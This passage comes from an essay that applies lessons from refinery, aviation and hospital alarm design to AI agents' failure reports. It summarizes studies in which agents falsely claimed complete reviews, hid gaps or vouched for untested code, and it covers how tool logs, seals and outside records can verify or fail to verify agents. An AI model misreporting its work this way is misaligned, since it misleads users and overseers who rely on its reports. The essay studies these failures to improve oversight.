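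*AgentSWE* (2026) provides a little evidence on false alarms. It had coding agents build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the record of what they did. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In four of them, the agent vouched for code whose final version had never run. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. That suggests users can usually believe an agent's bad news, but zero out of 21 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%. The agents also wrote their reports without a form that asked for limitations.

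### When the agent stops before the work is done

In the tasks by Zhu and colleagues, the failure appears in a short text the model has just read. In a long job, an agent may do only part of the work even though no tool fails. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used a test called OverclaimBench to measure how agents report such incomplete work.

The study gave agents five review jobs, including checking a billing service for security problems, vetting a set of mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to describe the scope of its review. Nothing was broken, and each collection of files was small enough to fit in every model's context. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned even one line that appeared in no other file.

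By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The reports on these 774 incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

- 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% did not disclose the gap.
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

The first two groups misled the user, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews did. The rate was above half for all 12 models.

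These counts also show that an agent's claim of complete coverage is weak evidence on such tasks. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed complete coverage in 409. Even if they claimed complete coverage in all 366, only 47% of such claims would be true.

Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Making the agent hand parts of the job to other agents led to more complete reviews but no more honesty about the incomplete ones, which misled the user 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The main agent may be repeating what its helpers told it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its Opus 5 model can pass on such claims without verifying them.

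The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection of files. They compared how many the agents missed:

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and under 2% when they had not, so unread text explains most of the misses. The false claim did not itself cause them. The agents that admitted a gap had missed the most, but their users had a warning, which matters because users are bad at finding such gaps unprompted.

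The researchers chose five demanding jobs because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to all agent work. A language model judged what each report claimed. Like the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, OverclaimBench doesn't measure false alarms, because the researchers grouped all runs that touched every file into one category, whatever the agent wrote.

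The two benchmarks suggest that an honest report about one visible failure does not reliably predict how the same model will report on long work. Misleading reports were far more common in OverclaimBench than in the other benchmark, even though no tool failed and no user applied pressure.

### Why training might teach agents to claim success

OverclaimBench suggests an explanation based on how companies train these models, which includes rewarding them for good responses. If the grader sees only a convincing final message, a false "I checked everything" can earn as much reward as a true one, and an honest admission may earn less. Claiming to have finished takes the model almost no effort, while doing the work takes more as tasks get longer, so the difference in effort should grow.

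They also describe a version in which the graders are not at fault. The training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did what it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then always have occurred together in training, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks in real use.

Both versions are hypotheses that the researchers did not test, though they cite some supporting evidence from OpenAI. OpenAI attributed an earlier model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the remedy was too narrow, as the researchers believe, or the graders were only part of the cause. A more direct test would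 be to train two copies of one model, grading one on its message alone and the other on its message checked against the log.

If the hypothesis is right, an agent's report would err mostly towards good news, because graders who prefer good news shaped it, whereas a worn sensor may read too high or too low. Asking the agent again, or asking another copy of the same model, would therefore not cancel the error.

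### The tool log as a separate sensor

Using a separate sensor is the lesson from alarm design that agents, as built, follow least. But the tool log already provides the material for one, since the harness normally writes it rather than the agent. If an agent falsely claims to have made 200 lookups, the log will still show only the lookups it made.

A program can check some of an agent's claims against the log without any judgement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lists several such checks, including whether a named tool ran, what input it received, the order of events and whether a recorded action shows up in the final state. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* gives examples that such a check would catch. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, and another reported sending its changes to a shared server when the log contained no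 such command.

Other claims go beyond anything in the log. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent tested a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The plugin started successfully in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. On the user's next attempt, it hung. The logged test was real, but it did not show that the plugin would start with the actual program. The same paper tested an automated detector for such reports and found that it missed some false claims and flagged some true ones. The paper concluded that the detector should support human review, not replace it.

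The log can also be wrong or incomplete, and usually only the harness writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. SWE-agent, a popular harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of its 28 runs with one model had this or a similar kind of gap.

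The missing calls had never run, so a count of completed lookups would still have been right. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing in those 33 records showed that anything was missing.

A seal, which is a code calculated from a log's contents, reveals later changes to the log but not entries that were false when written. Dai and colleagues made one harness write false entries as it ran, and its seal still checked out in all 28 runs. People reading carefully also missed most alterations. A panel flagged 37% of the records in which the researchers had altered one item, and 10% of the untouched ones.

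A separate record worked much better. A program outside the harness logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing this log with the harness's own record exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries flagged none of 84 clean records.

The researchers also altered a failing test result before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the outside message log contained the same false result. Only the process log revealed the change, because it had recorded that the test program ended with an error. As on Flight 447, a second source helped only if the fault had not already reached it.

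For actions that affect the outside world, someone else often holds the most independent record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail system shows four from the same account. Neither record shows whether the agent sent the fourth by a route that the log did not cover, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account.

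The bookkeeper would need different sources for different faults:

| What went wrong | Does the tool log expose it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped 14 invoices and claimed to have checked all 200 | Yes, 14 lookups are missing | Repeating the lookups |
| The 14 lookups timed out and the agent left this out | Yes, as errors | Repeating the lookups |
| The tool returned "ok" with 14 empty records | Partly, if someone thinks to look for empty results | The accounting database |
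| The harness lost an entry | No | A record kept outside the harness |
| A payment timed out but went through | No, the log shows only the timeout | The bank statement |
| The agent wrote "The accounts are in order" | No | Someone who knows the accounts |

The log is therefore independent of the agent's message but not of the tools or the harness. It covers the two faults the benchmarks measured: failures the agent saw but didn't report, and work it claimed but never did. For those, checking the message against the log could plausibly do what a separate sensor does.

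### What a test of log checks would need

There is still little direct evidence that such checks work in practice. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system that runs alongside a coding agent and links each claim in the agent's report to the recorded actions behind it, without relying on the agent's own account of its work. In one of their two examples, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that the function's tests passed. The links let a reviewer see which test covered which part of the function.

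This shows that a reviewer can trace a claim back to its evidence, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how many false claims the system reveals or how many true ones it casts doubt on. A language model decides which records belong together and which of them support a claim. The researchers acknowledge that it can get this wrong, and they call the result an audit aid "rather than a source of truth". If that model makes the same mistakes as the agent, the system is less independent of the agent.

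A proper test would use a few hundred invoice runs, most of them clean, with natural reports. In the rest, the researchers would introduce one fault at a time: timeouts, skipped invoices, empty records marked "ok", and entries missing from the log. A program would compare each report with the log and flag it or let it through. The researchers would then count hits, misses and false alarms for each fault.

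The clean runs matter most, because neither benchmark can be used to estimate false alarms without them. Dai and colleagues' experiment produced no false alarms on 84 clean records, but that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, if one run in 20 had a gap and the program caught all of them, about two flags in five would be false. Researchers would need about 300 clean runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

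The comparison should also check the same reports against a record kept outside the harness. If this exposed hardly any more false reports than the ordinary log did, the log would be independent enough for this kind of work. If it exposed many more, developers would have to add the outside record before users could rely on the check.

Finally, the researchers should update the harness partway through and repeat the runs with known faults. Boeing's 2015 retest established that an unwanted alert had disappeared. Repeating a run with a known timeout would show whether the update had removed an alert that people need.

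## Which remedies from alarm design have worked, and which suit agents?

Removing alerts that nobody needs to act on has the best record of the remedies from alarm design. One refinery cut its alarms more than thirtyfold, largely this way, and one hospital unit cut its audible alarms by 89%. It is less certain that people then respond better, because most programmes measured only the number of alarms. This remedy suits an AI agent's failure report well, since a short program can do most of the filtering on the agent's log. Remedies that depend on the reader trying harder have weaker support. The permission prompt, the one such remedy that developers have already built into agents, did badly in Anthropic's test.

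### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disturbed several units. The operators shut down most of the affected plant but kept one unit running. In that unit, a vessel's outlet valve had stuck shut although the control system showed it as open, an error much like that of the light at Three Mile Island. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare. About five hours after the storm, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and repairs cost about £48 million.

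The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. HSE concluded that many were unnecessary and that warnings of the real problem were lost among them.

The two operators could not have worked through that list in the time they had. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes tests in which professional operators needed between 19 and 26 seconds for each alarm. Even at 19 seconds each, 275 alarms take 87 minutes. The operators had 22 minutes between them in the 11-minute period, and they also had to run the plant during that time.

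### An alarm has to need a response

Several guides followed, and the best known are the British EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. Engineers still revise them. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published the fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

They define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator, which rules out many alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. Alarm management slides from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) give "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that should not be alarms.

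Engineers apply the definition through a process called rationalisation. A team that includes operators goes through the alarms and asks what each one is for, what the operator should do about it and how urgent it is. Alarms without a good answer go, and the team records its reasons for the rest. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from the three guides:

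| Measure, for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

Under this guidance, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The guides also suggest giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If far more than 5% of a plant's alarms are high priority, either the plant is very unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities badly.

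The most striking result among recent accounts comes from the Mina Abdullah refinery in Kuwait, where a new project had added 200,000 alarm points. After startup, one part of the project produced over 450 alarms an hour for each operator, or one every eight seconds. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, engineers at the company, built a database to compare the designers' intended alarm settings with those in the control system, and found discrepancies. A team then reviewed the alarms in workshops, and the count later fell more than thirtyfold.

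Even so, a thirtieth of 450 alarms an hour is 15, or 2.5 every ten minutes, which still counts as poor in the table. Some of the fall may also have come from a new plant settling down after its first months. The engineers reported the number of alarms but did not measure whether operators caught more problems.

*Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, a study of a chemical unit before and after rationalisation, points out that most standards measure the load on operators and few consider how operators respond. It judges alarms by how informative they are and whether operators can act on them.

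The distinction matters even more for agents. An agent can get a perfect score by reporting no failures, just as a refinery can reach its target by deleting alarms that it needed. For example, a report that leaves out all 14 timeouts in the bookkeeper's invoice run contains zero alerts. Judging or training an agent by the length of its failure list would reward the omissions that users are worst at noticing.

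### Forty lines reduced to two

The definition is easy to apply to an agent. If an invoice run logs 40 error lines, the bookkeeper needs to know which of them require a response, and when.

| Lines | What happened | Does the bookkeeper have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 lookups timed out, and timed out again on a retry | Yes, before approving the run |
| 5 | Five other lookups timed out once and then worked | No |
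| 3 | The database rejected a date format, and the agent corrected it | No |
| 2 | The agent paused because it had sent requests too quickly | No |
| 1 | One live order would not open, so the agent used the April export | Yes, by comparing one invoice with the live order |
| 1 | The database refused access to a folder that the task did not need | No, though the IT department might want to know |

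The 28 lines have one cause and need one response, so they become a single item with the invoice numbers attached. The line about the April export becomes a second item. The other 11 lines stay in the log.

Most of this needs no judgement. A program can look at the last attempt for each invoice and report the ones that never succeeded, whatever the agent wrote. The April export is harder to catch, because a program won't flag the use of another source unless someone has set it to. Lookups that returned "ok" with an empty record wouldn't appear in an error log.

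The rule also has to depend on the tool. If the agent had been paying invoices, the five lines for calls that "timed out once and then worked" could be the most important in the log, because each might mean that a supplier was paid twice.

Aviation guidance offers a way to shorten a report without hiding anything. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to aircraft makers, says that a crew that clears a message should be able to recall it for as long as the condition lasts, and should have some way to know that messages are stored out of view. Similarly, the invoice report could end with "11 other log entries needed no action" and a link to them. A bookkeeper could then tell a clean run from one in which the program found things and set them aside. Pilots of the 737 MAX could not make that kind of distinction when their alert was silent.

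The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing proposed changes on the past month's alarms to see what operators would have received. This is easy to do for agents because their logs are already text. A firm could run the new rule over last month's 20 reports and check whether it would have dropped anything that later turned out to matter.

None of these remedies has been tested directly with people who read agents' reports. The closest evidence is that agents were far more honest about failures when they had to fill in four fixed fields, but nobody measured whether readers acted on the reports.

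### How many alerts a person can handle

The target of about one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant recover. In experiments, performance has broken down only at much higher rates. In a study described by Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, students performed almost identically at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, although EEMUA's guide had called the upper rate "very likely to be unacceptable". Uhack (2010) found a severe drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators*. Professional operators began to build up a queue at 30, according to Chemical Processing. That is roughly what one would expect, because someone who needs 26 seconds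 for each alarm can deal with only 23 in ten minutes.

The students' times covered acknowledging an alarm and starting to correct the problem. The guides also include time for checking whether the correction works, so their lower target can be sensible even though people can click faster.

A bookkeeper reading a report has no incoming queue, so a rate per ten minutes means little, but the total number of items still matters. At 19 seconds a line, the 40-line log would take about 13 minutes to read, while the two items in the short report take well under a minute. That leaves the bookkeeper more time to deal with the unchecked invoices.

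Uhack also compared two alarm displays and found that people acknowledged alarms and responded to them significantly faster when the display grouped them by priority. A 2015 article of the same title found a significant difference between that display and a chronological one when alarms arrived at a rate of 20 in ten minutes. It recommended the grouped display and a limit of one alarm a minute. An agent's log is chronological, and an agent that summarises its work step by step will tend to keep that order. The order hardly matters in a report of two items, but a report of 20 should put the urgent ones first.

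### Warnings, cautions and advisories

Aircraft makers have to rank alerts by law. The rule, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sets three levels according to how soon the crew has to know about a problem and how soon they have to respond. Applied to the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Level | What the crew needs to do | An equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know at once and respond at once | The agent may have paid a supplier twice, and the bank will release the payments in an hour |
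| Caution | Know at once and respond afterwards | 14 invoices are unchecked, and the bookkeeper is about to approve the run |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps respond later | One order came from the April export |

Cockpit warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound. An advisory usually needs only a visual cue on a display that the crew scans regularly. Software has no such rule, but agents' reports can follow the same principle. A possible double payment should reach the bookkeeper by phone message as well as in the report. A caution belongs in the report's first sentence, and an advisory can come after the results.

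Aviation's alert colours also suit agents' reports. Warnings are red, and cautions are amber or yellow. An advisory may be any colour except red or green, because green usually means that things are normal. A green tick beside "Reconciliation complete, 14 skipped" would therefore break this rule.

Who assigns the alert level matters more for an agent than for an aircraft. Aircraft makers decide in advance, document their reasons and have to show the regulator that the scheme works. An agent that ranks its own failures could call the 14 timeouts a minor note, especially if its training has favoured good news. It would be safer for the firm to write a short list of conditions that always count as warnings or cautions, such as any payment with an unknown outcome, and have a program apply it.

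Under the FAA's guidance, alerting systems should also hold back an alert if the distraction or the crew's response could cause a hazard, if the alert tells the crew nothing they need, or if one higher-level alert can replace several that follow from the same fault. The manufacturer has to test these rules for particular phases of flight, including take-off and landing, and show that a delayed alert does no harm. Air France 447 shows why this matters, since a rule meant to prevent false warnings silenced its stall warning during a stall.

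An agent has to decide whether to interrupt the bookkeeper during a run or save the problem for the report. Waiting is harmless if nothing later depends on the failed step. If the database stops responding at invoice 30 and the agent would otherwise spend the next hour recording 170 timeouts, one message at the third failure is worth the interruption. If a single lookup fails, the agent can leave it for the report.

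Even a well-ranked warning works only if someone acts on it. HSE's *Control systems* advises engineers to assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, or at best one time in 100 if the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The people approving an agent's commands in Anthropic's test failed far more often than that, though they had no defined response and little to lose.

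Suppose that in one run in 50, the agent would repeat a $2,000 payment unless someone stopped it. With no alert, the firm loses an average of $40 a run. An alert that prevents nine in ten of these repeat payments cuts the loss to $4. If only 13.6% of users act on the alert, as in Anthropic's test, the firm still loses about $35. It would do better to have the harness refuse a second payment until somebody has checked the bank statement. Safety engineers likewise add automatic shutdowns because an alarm is a poor last line of defence.

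### Removing false alarms, and some true ones

Hospitals have reduced alarms mainly by changing monitor settings or by using software to classify alarms as real or false.

Changing monitor settings can greatly reduce the number of alarms. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a heart unit at Boston Medical Center where staff stopped the audible alarms for minor conditions and adjusted the default heart rate limits. Audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and staff reported no harm from missed events. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, Graham and Cvach (2010) reported a 43% fall in critical monitor alarms after nurses revised the defaults and learned to set limits for individual patients.

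Both were before-and-after comparisons on a single unit, so other changes on the unit could have contributed to the results. A small unit would also need a long time to detect any rare deaths caused by silencing alarms. Fewer alarms may not lead to faster responses, since in the larger video study of nurses, the number of recent false or trivial alarms did not affect response time.

Other hospitals have found the approach harder to repeat. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study in which new default settings and standard training were not enough to make the alarm system safer. Nurses in that study complained that the monitors were too complicated to adjust. Sowan and colleagues therefore gave 30 intensive-care nurses 40 common tasks on a monitor of the type they used at work. Only two of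 the tasks were completed by all the nurses. Half of the nurses could not troubleshoot a false heart alarm, and 21 could not verify which blood pressure reading had set off an alarm.

A programme that relies on nurses to tailor alarm limits to each patient will struggle if many nurses can't find the setting. An agent that lets users choose what it reports could have the same problem. Most people will keep the defaults, and some will switch off more than they meant to.

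Plant operators have a safer way to silence a nuisance alarm, called shelving, which hides the alarm for a limited time and then restores it automatically. Aircraft rules require a clear sign that the crew has suppressed an alert. An agent's invoice reports could use both ideas. If the user hides the notice "used the April export", it could return after a month, and each report until then could include a note that the user has hidden it. Permission rules for agents would also benefit from an expiry date and a visible reminder.

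Software filters that remove false alarms can also remove true ones. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019) describes three attempts to recognise false heart alarms. An algorithm by Aboukhalil and colleagues removed 59.7% of the false alarms and none of the true ones for four types of rhythm, but it removed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill. Li and colleagues removed no true alarms, but they removed only 19.7% of the false ones for ventricular tachycardia.

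Au-Yeung and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on 750 alarms that experts had labelled, then tested it on 500 others. It removed 86% of the false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but also 12% of the true ones. If a ward had 1,000 such alarms and 100 were real, the filter would leave 214 alarms, of which 88 were real. The share that were real would rise from 10% to 41%, but 12 real alarms would never sound. Au-Yeung and colleagues warn that missed alarms can end in death and that nobody has achieved a perfect result on any dataset.

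The acceptable number of missed true alarms depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The competition that supplied the alarms penalized each missed true alarm as much as five false ones. Au-Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right ratio would take a long analysis, which they did not attempt.

For the invoice agent, a missed gap costs the firm about $200 and a false flag costs $3 for a five-minute search, so one miss costs as much as about 67 false flags. In the earlier example, 1,000 runs produced 50 real limitations and 95 false ones. A filter that removed 85% of the false flags and 5% of the real ones, as Au-Yeung's program did across all five rhythms, would save about $240 in searches and lose about $500 in missed gaps. On those costs alone, the firm should not use the filter.

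The calculation changes if false flags make the bookkeeper careless with the real ones, as laboratory work suggests they may. The filter would pay for itself if removing false flags led the bookkeeper to catch just two more of the real gaps. A firm could use its own logs to find out whether this happens, but the answer for invoices won't hold for payments, where a single miss can cost ten times as much.

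Filtering also has the best evidence from agents. Anthropic's automated check involved the same tradeoff, with fewer wrong blocks but more misses, and it still caught far more of the planted commands than the people did.

### Showing how likely a fault is

An ordinary alarm has two states, so its designer has to choose one threshold and accept either false alarms or misses. A graded alarm has several levels that show how likely it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested graded alarms on people who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitor estimated how likely a signal was and showed this by colour or announced it in a synthetic voice. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

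The benefit comes from being able to tell alerts apart. Nurses had this ability, but the testers approving an agent's commands mostly didn't use it. Suppose the detector that raised 590 alerts, 95 of them real, had a second clue, such as whether a retry also failed, that let it mark 100 alerts "likely", 80 of them real. The remaining 490 "possible" alerts would contain 15 real failures. The user could find 80 of the 95 failures with 100 checks, then decide whether finding the last 15 is worth another 490.

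Colour-coded levels only work if they reflect how reliable each claim is. Colours chosen by the agent could be as unreliable as its prose, since a model that falsely writes "I checked all 200" would presumably mark that claim green.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave physicians working with a language model colour-coded confidence signals. These signals suit a diagnosis, which can be more or less probable and which the physician can reconsider. They suit an agent's report of its own actions less well, because whether the agent looked up an invoice, for example, is already settled and the log usually contains the answer.

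For a report on finished work, it would therefore make more sense to grade the evidence than the agent's confidence. Three labels would cover most of the invoice run and the corrections after it:

- Confirmed: the log shows the purchase order coming back, or shows the agent reading a correction back from the ledger.
- Unknown: the agent sent a payment or a correction, and no reply arrived.
- Not done: the log shows no successful attempt.

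A program can assign all three labels from the log, and each suggests a different response. "Unknown" is the one plain reports tend to leave out, because a writer summarising a long run is likely to report an unknown result as "done" or "failed". The labels would still be wrong wherever the log is wrong, and experiments have yet to show whether readers treat them differently.

### Letting people see the system fail

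Telling people that a machine makes mistakes has little effect, but showing them the mistakes seems to have more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

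People who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more, but their checking was still incomplete. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Bahner and colleagues conclude that the training reduces the risk but does not remove it.

The closest test with agents supports this, since programmers fixed more silent defects after learning how well their first solutions had done. But the effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly, so the benefit of one demonstration on the first day is unlikely to last a year, and people would need repeated refreshers.

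Airport security does this with software that occasionally adds the image of a fake weapon to the X-ray picture of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. A firm could do the same with agent reports. It could remove the sentence about the 14 timeouts from a copy of a real run's report, send the copy to the bookkeeper, and hold any approval until it has told them about the test. Anthropic's test of permission prompts worked in much the same way.

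The drills would also show how often the bookkeeper finds a hidden gap, and therefore whether searching the log is worthwhile. Estimates would be rough at first. A bookkeeper who caught five gaps in 12 monthly drills might have a true rate anywhere from 15% to 72%. Combining several people's results would narrow that range.

Drills take up time with deliberately falsified reports, and people may come to treat any odd detail as a trick. The drills should copy the failures that agents actually produce, because practice at spotting wrong amounts won't necessarily help people notice missing invoices.

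### Making people stop before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Its 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, some with an AI suggestion and an explanation. To slow people down, one version of the software showed the suggestion only if the person asked for it, another made the person decide first and then allowed a change, and a third imposed a 30-second wait.

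People with these versions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got the suggestion with an explanation, although they still followed some. Participants least liked the versions that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the remedy may do least for the users who need it most. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tried a gentler version that gives people only part of the explanation and has them work out the rest, and it also reduced over-reliance.

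Permission prompts are already a kind of pause, but they stop the agent and require almost nothing of the person. Buçinca's pauses either gave people time to look at the problem or made them produce an answer. The failure of permission prompts therefore doesn't show that every pause would fail, but it does show that a pause can fail when it appears 50 times in a session.

Making the bookkeeper wait 30 seconds before approving an invoice report would cost about 30 cents at $36 an hour. The wait would probably achieve little, because the final message contains nothing to check the claim against. Asking the bookkeeper to make a judgment before seeing the report is no better if they have no idea how many invoices should fail to match.

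Another option is to make the bookkeeper type in the number of purchase orders that came back before approving the run. But if that number is printed beside the box, the bookkeeper will probably copy it without taking it in, as operators did with the figures in Bainbridge's plant logs. It would be better to ask for a decision, such as "14 invoices have no purchase order. Run them again, check them by hand or approve without them?" This question has no answer to copy, and each choice has consequences.

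The question should appear only when a program has compared the report with the log and found something unresolved. If that happens in one run in 20, a bookkeeper with a weekly run would see the question two or three times a year, too rarely for clicking through to become a habit. But the bookkeeper would also come to rely on the program to show the question when it's needed, so somebody has to plant a known timeout now and then to check that the question still appears.
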